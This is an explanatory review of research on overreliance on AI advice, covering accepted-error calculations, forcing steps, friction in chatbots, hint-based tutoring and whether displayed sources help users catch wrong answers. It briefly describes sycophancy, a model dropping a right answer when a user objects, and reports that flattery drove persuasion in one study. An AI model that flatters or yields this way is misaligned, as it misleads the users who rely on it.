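# Interface design and model training as ways to reduce overreliance on AI

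## What is overreliance, and where can interface design or model training act on it?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer or advice when it is wrong. For example, a lawyer might file a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, or a programmer might ship AI-suggested code that contains a security hole. The opposite mistake, underreliance, means rejecting an answer or advice that is right and would have helped. People rely appropriately when they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Both mistakes are older than chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called them the misuse and disuse of automation.

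Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. If nobody had put up a sign, the driver would still have accepted wrong advice, but would have had no contrary evidence to discount. Designers may be able to help in the second case by supplying the missing evidence, but this may do nothing in the first, where the driver already had evidence and discounted it.

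*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as an observable action and trust as an attitude that may or may not lead to it. Someone can distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence are not necessarily a guide to whether people rely appropriately. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for recording which of its answers they accept.

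### The interface, the model and the system prompt

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a power bank can go in a checked suitcase. Airlines require spare lithium batteries to travel in the cabin, so the right answer is no. The chatbot replies that a power bank is fine in the hold as long as it is switched off.

The interface layer is everything the product puts around the model's text: layout, links, indicators, delays, warnings and required steps. The company behind the chatbot could leave the sentence about the hold unchanged and still place a link to the airline's battery rules under the reply, colour the reply amber to signal low confidence, or make the traveller type a guess before the reply appears.

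The model layer is the behaviour fixed by training, which is present in every product that uses the model. Training might improve the model's knowledge of baggage rules. It might also teach the model to hedge unreliable answers, using wording such as "I'm not sure" to signal doubt. And it might reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or validating users when this is not warranted. A sycophantic model that first gave the right answer would abandon it once the traveller objected that nobody minded last time.

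The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product's developer gives the model, falls between interface design and model training. An airline that runs the same model in its own app could instruct it to answer baggage questions only from the airline's policy, and to tell customers when the policy does not cover their case. These instructions would change the model's behaviour without retraining, but only inside the airline's app.

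Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance in a similar way. They list human-like language, sycophancy and expressions of certainty as features of the model, and explanations, interface design and friction as features of the system around it. The third group is users' own limits, including their attention, experience and cognitive biases. Product teams and model developers can't remove these limits, so interface design and model training have to account for them.

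### Counting accepted errors

Let the error rate, e, be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, and let wrong-answer acceptance, a, be the share of those wrong answers that users accept. Then, as a share of all answers:

accepted errors = e × a

If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and users accept 80% of the wrong ones, users accept 8 errors in every 100 answers. A more accurate model that halves e brings the figure down to 4, and so does a redesign that halves a. (Which of the two is easier to achieve in practice is a separate question.)

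Underreliance has a similar formula. Let right-answer acceptance, c, be the share of right answers that users accept. The share of all answers that are right but rejected is then (1 − e) × (1 − c). Interface design affects a and c. Training can affect them too, by changing how the model answers, and it can also lower e by making the model more accurate.

The rates also affect each other. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly came to overrely on a highly accurate system and underrelied on a poor one. If e falls from 10% to 5% but a rises from 80% to 95% because users relax, accepted errors fall from 8 to 4.75 in 100. They would have fallen to 4 if a had stayed at 80%.

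Wrong-answer acceptance has a weakness as evidence about influence, because it lumps together two kinds of people: those whom the AI misled and those who would have made the same mistake alone. For the harm done, the lumping is fine, since the traveller loses the power bank either way. To find out what the AI's advice changed, a researcher has to know what people thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They compute two ratios, both from cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start:

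- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept their own answer.

Here is an invented record of one person answering twenty yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on fourteen and wrong on six, so its error rate, e, is 30%.

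| User's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | | 20 | 17 | 13 |

Relative AI reliance is 75%, because the user switched in 6 of the 8 cases in the second row. Relative self-reliance is 25%, because the user held firm in 1 of the 4 cases in the third row. This user is readily corrected by the AI but also easily misled by it. Wrong-answer acceptance, which combines the third and fourth rows, is 5 of 6, or 83%. The user finishes with 13 right answers, more than the 10 they had alone but fewer than the AI's 14.

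### Why lower acceptance is not the goal

Two hypothetical redesigns of the product both cut the number of accepted answers from 17 to 14. One adds a stern general warning, which makes the user warier of every answer. The other gives the user a way to spot bad answers.

| | Original | General warning | Help in spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
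| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Final answers right | 13 | 12 | 16 |

The user accepts the AI's advice equally often under each redesign. The general warning reduces accepted errors from 5 to 4, but the user ends up with fewer right answers than before because wariness also leads them to reject two more good corrections.

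Schoeffer and colleagues work through the general case. With two possible answers, where rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, final accuracy is (1 − e) × c + e × (1 − a), where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and a is the share of its wrong ones that the person accepts. In their example, an AI is right on seven decisions out of ten and the person accepts seven of its recommendations. Final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven. A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate. If that rate is 70%, expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, whereas accepting everything would give 70%. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, an intervention that lowers a and c by the same amount makes decisions worse on average. It may still be worth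 having where accepting an error does far more harm than missing correct advice, as with a drug dose, but somebody should make that argument openly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the two problems, with one loss for following the AI at the wrong overall rate and another for failing to tell the cases apart.

In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), casting the AI as a devil's advocate instead of having it recommend an answer reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI was performing well or badly. An overall score for appropriate reliance can also improve with little change in overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without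 (40.0%), and the analysis found no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

### How often people follow a wrong chatbot

Underreliance can be a larger problem than overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple classifier that was wrong on half the reviews shown. Participants who got the advice without explanations kept their own correct answer 72% of the time when the classifier was wrong. When they started with a wrong answer and the classifier was right, they switched to its answer only 30% of the time.

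That classifier gave only a verdict, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons, and the results look different. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and coins the phrase "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. (In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Beside each puzzle was a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could choose to consult. Hidden instructions, varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made the assistant give either the right answer or the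 intuitive wrong one, each with a short rationale. Because the errors came from those instructions, the results are evidence about people and have little bearing on what GPT-4o could solve.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the assistant opened it on a little over half the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right (c in the notation above) and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong (a). Roughly half the answers were wrong, so people accepted about 40 errors for every 100 consultations.

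Some of those people would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the AI. The experiment did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, so relative self-reliance can't be calculated, but the advice's effect can be estimated by comparison with a group who worked without AI. That group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 14-point loss with a wrong assistant is an average that includes the 47% of cases in which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, the loss when people did consult the assistant was about 27 points.

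People with the assistant were more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 without it, even though about half the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who by chance received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings did not differ reliably between puzzles where the assistant had been right and those where it had been wrong.

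In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline lowered accuracy overall, but it hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice they had asked for (72.3% with the deadline, 74.6% without). Time pressure may therefore explain less of overreliance than one would guess.

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The share of wrong AI answers they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they followed right AI answers slightly more often too (92.2% against 87.6%). Both changes are consistent with people getting better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, though the accuracy figures are less encouraging.

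| Puzzles solved in the third experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved results in every column but did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice. Motivated people did about 19 points worse with a wrong assistant than with no assistant, while the gap in the unmotivated group was about 12 points. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the "without AI" column rests on a single puzzle per person.

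Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together. Two later studies tested them separately, on other tasks. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied payment by itself. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, gaining or losing ten cents per answer raised the share of correct answers among those with AI access from 10% to 17%. People with no AI and no money at stake answered 28% correctly.

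Feedback seems to matter more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Outside a laboratory, chatbot users mostly don't get such feedback. The traveller with the power bank may learn at the check-in desk that the reply was wrong, but someone who asked about a medieval battle or a tax rule may never find out.

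All of these rates come from low-stakes puzzles and quiz questions, and from assistants that experimenters had made wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be. They show that *a* can be very high, but researchers have to measure it in a live product to know its value there.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking an answer is often not worth the effort. Suppose the user values the time and effort of a check at k, and would lose L by acting on a wrong answer. If e is the chance that the answer is wrong, a check that always catches the error is worth making only when e × L is greater than k. A traveller who expects the chatbot to be wrong once in fifty questions, and who stands to lose a $20 power bank, faces an expected loss of 40 cents, which few people would spend ten minutes on an airline's website to avoid. People who sensibly skip such checks will therefore accept some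 wrong answers. They do adjust to the stakes to some degree. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when a right answer matters a good deal to them, as in an email to a boss, than when it matters little, as in labelling the mood of a tweet. An interface can reduce k, for instance with a link that opens on the exact rule.

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out sensible delegation by choosing questions on which deferring to the AI was a bad policy, but people still deferred. In their first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in some search engines, refusals fell from 35% to 1%. The test is imperfect because participants may well have expected the AI to be as accurate as other chatbots they knew, so deferring could still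 have been reasonable from their perspective.

Fluent text also seems reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models word invented facts as smoothly and confidently as true ones, and that users take this fluency for a sign of knowledge. In the film experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Jones and colleagues found that a live exchange with an assistant persuaded people substantially more than a one-line hint naming the same answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. These are features of how a model talks, so they are a natural target for training.

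Finally, errors are hard to see. People tend to ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so they lack the knowledge to recognize a bad reply. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from random ones. A user can learn that a chatbot is weak on baggage rules and check those replies, but experience does not help with mistakes that follow no pattern. Better models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions. These models were frequently right where the experiment's own model had failed, but all three got the hardest question wrong. A user who has just seen a model answer several obscure questions correctly has little reason to suspect the next reply, unless the model's wording or the interface marks it as doubtful.

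## Does making people pause or think first reduce overreliance?

Making people pause or think first reduces overreliance in some experiments but not in others. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for adding a step to the interface that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Friction is designers' broader term for any effort or delay they add on purpose.

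A good forcing step lowers wrong-answer acceptance (*a*) a lot and right-answer acceptance (*c*) very little.

### Five ways to slow a user down

Take the traveller with the power bank again, just before the chatbot gives its wrong answer. The product could intervene in several ways:

- It could ask the traveller to answer first, then show the reply and allow a change of mind. A traveller who has already said no will notice the disagreement and may look into it.
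- It could impose a wait. If the reply takes 30 seconds to appear, the traveller may form a guess in the meantime. If the reply appears at once but the traveller can't move on for ten seconds, there is time to reread it.
- It could give help only on request, hiding the reply behind a button. Some people will then work the question out alone, but the button does little for those who press it. (Shaw and Nave's assistant was optional in this way, and people who opened it still followed most of its wrong answers.)
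- It could offer hints in place of an answer, for instance by asking what the airline says about lithium batteries. The traveller then has no finished answer to copy.
- It could demand a reason before acceptance. The traveller would have to write why the reply seems right, or name something it takes for granted, such as that the cabin and the hold have the same rules.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace each meal's highest-carbohydrate ingredient with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from about ten options each. A simulated AI suggested swaps, identifying the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing something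 already low in carbohydrate.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with a short explanation and, in one version, a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation only after people clicked to see them, gave their own answer, or waited 30 seconds. Each person worked with two designs assigned at random.

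| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did much better on the same meals, so the steps prevented a little under half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, people copied the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without, a difference that chance could explain.

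Accuracy across all meals hardly moved, even though people caught more errors. If they did better when the AI was wrong and no better overall, they probably did somewhat worse when it was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages in the table imply that correct choices on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. (The published averages are imprecise enough that the true drop could be zero.)

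If that drop is real, it matters more as AI improves. Forcing steps raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points on meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points on meals where it was right. These effects cancel out when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Unless errors are especially harmful, adding a forcing step to every answer from an accurate chatbot seems unwise.

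People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though neither difference was statistically significant. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do on meals where its AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thought. In the half that enjoyed it more, forcing steps cut acceptance of wrong AI answers from 77% to 57%. In the other half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete decisions that were correct rose from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to 6% in the second. Forcing steps may therefore mainly help people who already like to think, although the two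 halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient (21 and 17 points), and the analysis looked at each half separately without testing whether their benefits differed. Only the half that enjoyed effortful thought more gave the forcing designs significantly lower ratings for trust and preference.

### Doctors who answered first and then gave way

A more recent experiment found no benefit from answering first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but during the experiment its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Half the participants saw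 the AI's verdict before they listened. The others classified each recording themselves, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, 52% of final answers were correct among people who had answered first, and 65% were correct among those who had seen the AI's verdict first. There were only two possible classifications, so every wrong final answer agreed with the AI. The first group therefore accepted the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, and the second group 35% of the time.

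The doctors' unaided first answers did not become less accurate over the experiment, so the problem arose when they revised those answers. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led the doctors to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only one in eight mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

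Forty-eight people are too few to conclude that answering first does harm. The final block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure in a clinical task, an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps did worst with participants low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

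One possible explanation is that a forcing step only gives people a chance to use what they know. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal may spot the bread that the AI missed. A doctor who thinks they heard a faint murmur can replay the recording but may still be unsure, in which case it seems safer to trust a machine with a reputation for accuracy.

### Forcing steps around chatbots

Those experiments dealt with short verdicts, but a chatbot may produce a plan and a long draft based on it, which gives the user far more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article and analysing product reviews. Each came with a plan and draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained an error that the researchers had planted to see whether users would catch it. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential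 step and one included irrelevant steps.

Before giving their final verdict on the draft, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The evidence is weak for Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. The group that got this question missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the what-if group, which missed the most. But no group did significantly better than the control group, which just clicked "Proceed". In a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were about half as high with the assumptions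 question as in the control group. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives little reason to think that either question helps people catch errors.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to go back to parts of the plan and source material they had skipped. Participants in the main experiment rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but people who answered both did not catch significantly more errors than the control group. A firm that chose a forcing step based on how helpful users found it could easily choose one that doesn't help them catch errors.

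Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built friction into every exchange with a chatbot. Their 24 participants wrote short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six awkward versions of it:

| Version | What the user had to put up with |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts of at least 20 words, and replies about half as long as the prompt |
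| User Echo | Drafting an answer before the chatbot replied |
| Hold Reveal | A blurred reply, readable only while holding down four keys |
| Timer Lockout | A hidden reply, readable for 15 seconds at a time |
| Less is More | One sentence per reply |
| Elenchus | Questions in place of answers |

Chen and Gero did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so their experiment is mainly evidence about how much friction slows people down and how they react to it. Writing a paragraph took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with Think Multiplier. All six versions were slower, on average, than writing without AI.

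In return, people felt more strongly that the writing was their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it. Average recall, scored out of 1, was 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 when people wrote alone. User Echo was the only version that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, they could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose. Similarly, the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did their own thinking first but were then free to disregard it.

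Some participants found ways around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach Think Multiplier's minimum length, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Others used the AI less. "I just wrote it myself," one person said of Timer Lockout. That is a good outcome if the chatbot would have been wrong and a bad one if it would have helped, but the timer works the same way in both cases.

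### Slowing people only when they trust too much

A product could add friction only when users are most likely to accept an error. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

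Both high and low trust in the AI predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When a participant's latest rating was above 8, one version of the system imposed a ten-second pause after showing the AI's answer. Another gave a counter-explanation, meaning one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. Both reduced overreliance. All participants had already answered first, so these reductions were in addition to any effect of that step.

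Counter-explanations worked less well when the system showed them on every question. With an overconfident AI, they left highly trusting users worse off than no intervention did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

They also tested a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. This version gave people an argument for the other answer when their trust was high and an argument for the model's own answer when their trust was low. (It used only arguments that the model had itself produced while working on the question.)

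| Llama 3.1 assisting with science questions | No intervention | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low trust: kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers right, at high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is the best reply so far to the objection that friction makes people reject good advice. Accuracy rose because the system added doubt only for people inclined to trust the AI too much, and added support for those inclined to trust it too little. However, each group in this test had only 30 people, and each of the doctors' groups had only 20. Participants were also paid for right answers and told the correct answer immediately. In Shaw and Nave's study, that combination made participants override more wrong AI answers even without friction.

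The main practical difficulty is that a chatbot normally has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers. None scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust, on a measure where 1 is perfect. A product could ask users for a rating after every reply, but that would add more friction. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and using the AI's uncertainty to help identify those cases. That would work only if the AI's uncertainty predicted its errors well.

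### Hints in place of answers

The largest experiment on withholding answers took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to one of three forms of help with mathematics. One group had only their notes and textbook, a second also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students worked on practice problems with their assigned help and then took an exam without any help.

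| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues wrote that students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch". The tutor largely prevented the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students who practised alone with a textbook matched the tutored students' exam scores, despite solving far fewer practice problems.

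Both chatbots ran on the same model, and a system prompt made one of them a tutor. The ordinary version's instructions were to help students and follow their requests. The tutor's instructions, which drew on input from teachers, were to help with the step where a student was stuck without giving the full solution. A school could write such instructions itself. The trial is therefore not a pure test of either interface design or training.

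It also tests learning more than overreliance. A student who copies a correct answer has accepted good advice but may still learn nothing. The two are indirectly connected, because people who never learn to solve a problem will find it harder to notice when an AI gets it wrong. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of empirical studies, warns that using general-purpose chatbots without teaching support can harm critical thinking.

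Hints may even be the wrong choice for catching errors. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on incorrect answers when given a partial AI solution than when given no explanation, and less likely still when given a complete one. This is probably because a full solution gives the user every step to check. A hint leaves more of the work to the user, which helps a student practice but doesn't much help a nurse check a dose.

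Hints may also reduce copying in writing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote about a short story and reused more of the AI's text when they saw a finished response than when they saw an outline. But the finished response came with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

### Does the effect last?

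Little is known about whether people keep thinking harder after weeks of forced pauses. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, and the sessions on writing plans and on awkward chatbots lasted about an hour. The school trial lasted longer, but it measured what students had learned, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep checking AI answers once a pause or a question has become routine.

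The effect may fade with repeated use. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing steps can make automation bias worse, and points to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. The participant who padded prompts with repeated letters found that trick within a single session. Someone who faces the same question before every answer for a month will probably learn the quickest way past it. Chen and Gero cite studies of friction in phone and social media apps that found more deliberate use along with annoyance, but using an app less is different from catching its mistakes. They leave studying chatbot friction over days or weeks to future research.

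Firms also have a commercial reason to hesitate over forcing steps. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist systems that include them and adopt simpler ones. None of these experiments let participants switch to a competitor, so we don't know how many users a firm would lose. But a chatbot would be hard to sell if using it to write a paragraph took longer than writing the paragraph oneself.

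One compromise is to make friction optional. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with Study Mode, a ChatGPT setting that works through problems step by step. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted something similar, with questions while they were forming ideas and direct answers on request. An optional setting annoys fewer customers, but it protects only those who switch it on, and students who just want an answer have little reason to do so.

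## Do displayed sources help people catch wrong answers?

Displayed sources help people catch some wrong answers, but most users rarely open them, and a source that only looks relevant may make a wrong answer more convincing. Unlike a pause, a source can supply a fact the user lacks, such as the airline's rule on power banks.

### From a link to a rejected answer

Suppose the chatbot again replies that a power bank can go in the hold if it is switched off, and this time a link follows the sentence. For the link to save the power bank, four things have to happen:

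1. The link leads to a page that settles the question.
2. The traveller opens it.
3. The traveller compares the page with the reply and notices that they conflict.
4. The traveller rejects the reply and moves the power bank to the cabin bag.

Each step can fail. The linked page may be about laptops, which many airlines do allow in the hold if they are switched off. The traveller may never open the link, taking its presence as proof that somebody has checked. If they do open it, they may read the laptop rule and assume it covers power banks too. Or they may doubt the reply but be in too much of a hurry to repack.

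If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the link would prevent only 24% of the errors the traveller would otherwise accept.

### How often people open sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined what 900 US adults did after searching Google in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The 1% figure is approximate because Pew re-ran the searches in April and recorded at most three links per summary, which could miss some clicks. Pew also counted a click on any page listed in both the summary and the ordinary results as a summary click, which could overstate the figure.

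Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment in January and February 2026. About a thousand people installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from some of them. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The researchers later put the fall in clicks at 39.8% in ProMarket. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the summary and 54% without. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches. These figures cover clicks on all unpaid links to outside sites, so they don't measure how often people check a summary's sources, but they show that people with a summary visit fewer pages where they might discover that it is wrong.

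Some participants got Google's AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a chatbot. They made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search among people using Google normally. The comparison is rough because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or bypassed the extension.

In December 2026, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites appearing daily in those features get a higher click rate there than in Search overall, as Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked did not, but they were not a representative sample. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a check of ten sites in which the AI features' combined click rate was under half that of web search.

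*AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) cites figures from GWI, a market research company, that seem to conflict with Pew's. In GWI's data, 50% of daily users of Google's AI summaries click sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. The two sets of figures may be compatible, because someone who opens one source a week can count as a person who clicks, whereas Pew counted every visit.

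Click records don't show whether a user clicked a source to check a claim or just to read more. They also don't show whether the answer was wrong, so researchers need experiments in which they control the answers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions. Each question had two possible answers and came with a prewritten reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. Most of the links led to accurate and relevant pages.

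| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

(People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first column because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to an explanation usefully reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but only from 83% to 77%.

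One reason is that people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time. The rate was 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and just under 20% when there were no sources. Some of that difference may exist because more careful people chose to open sources.

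People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes) than when they did not (1.1 minutes). The extra minute may not be worth it for a trivia question.

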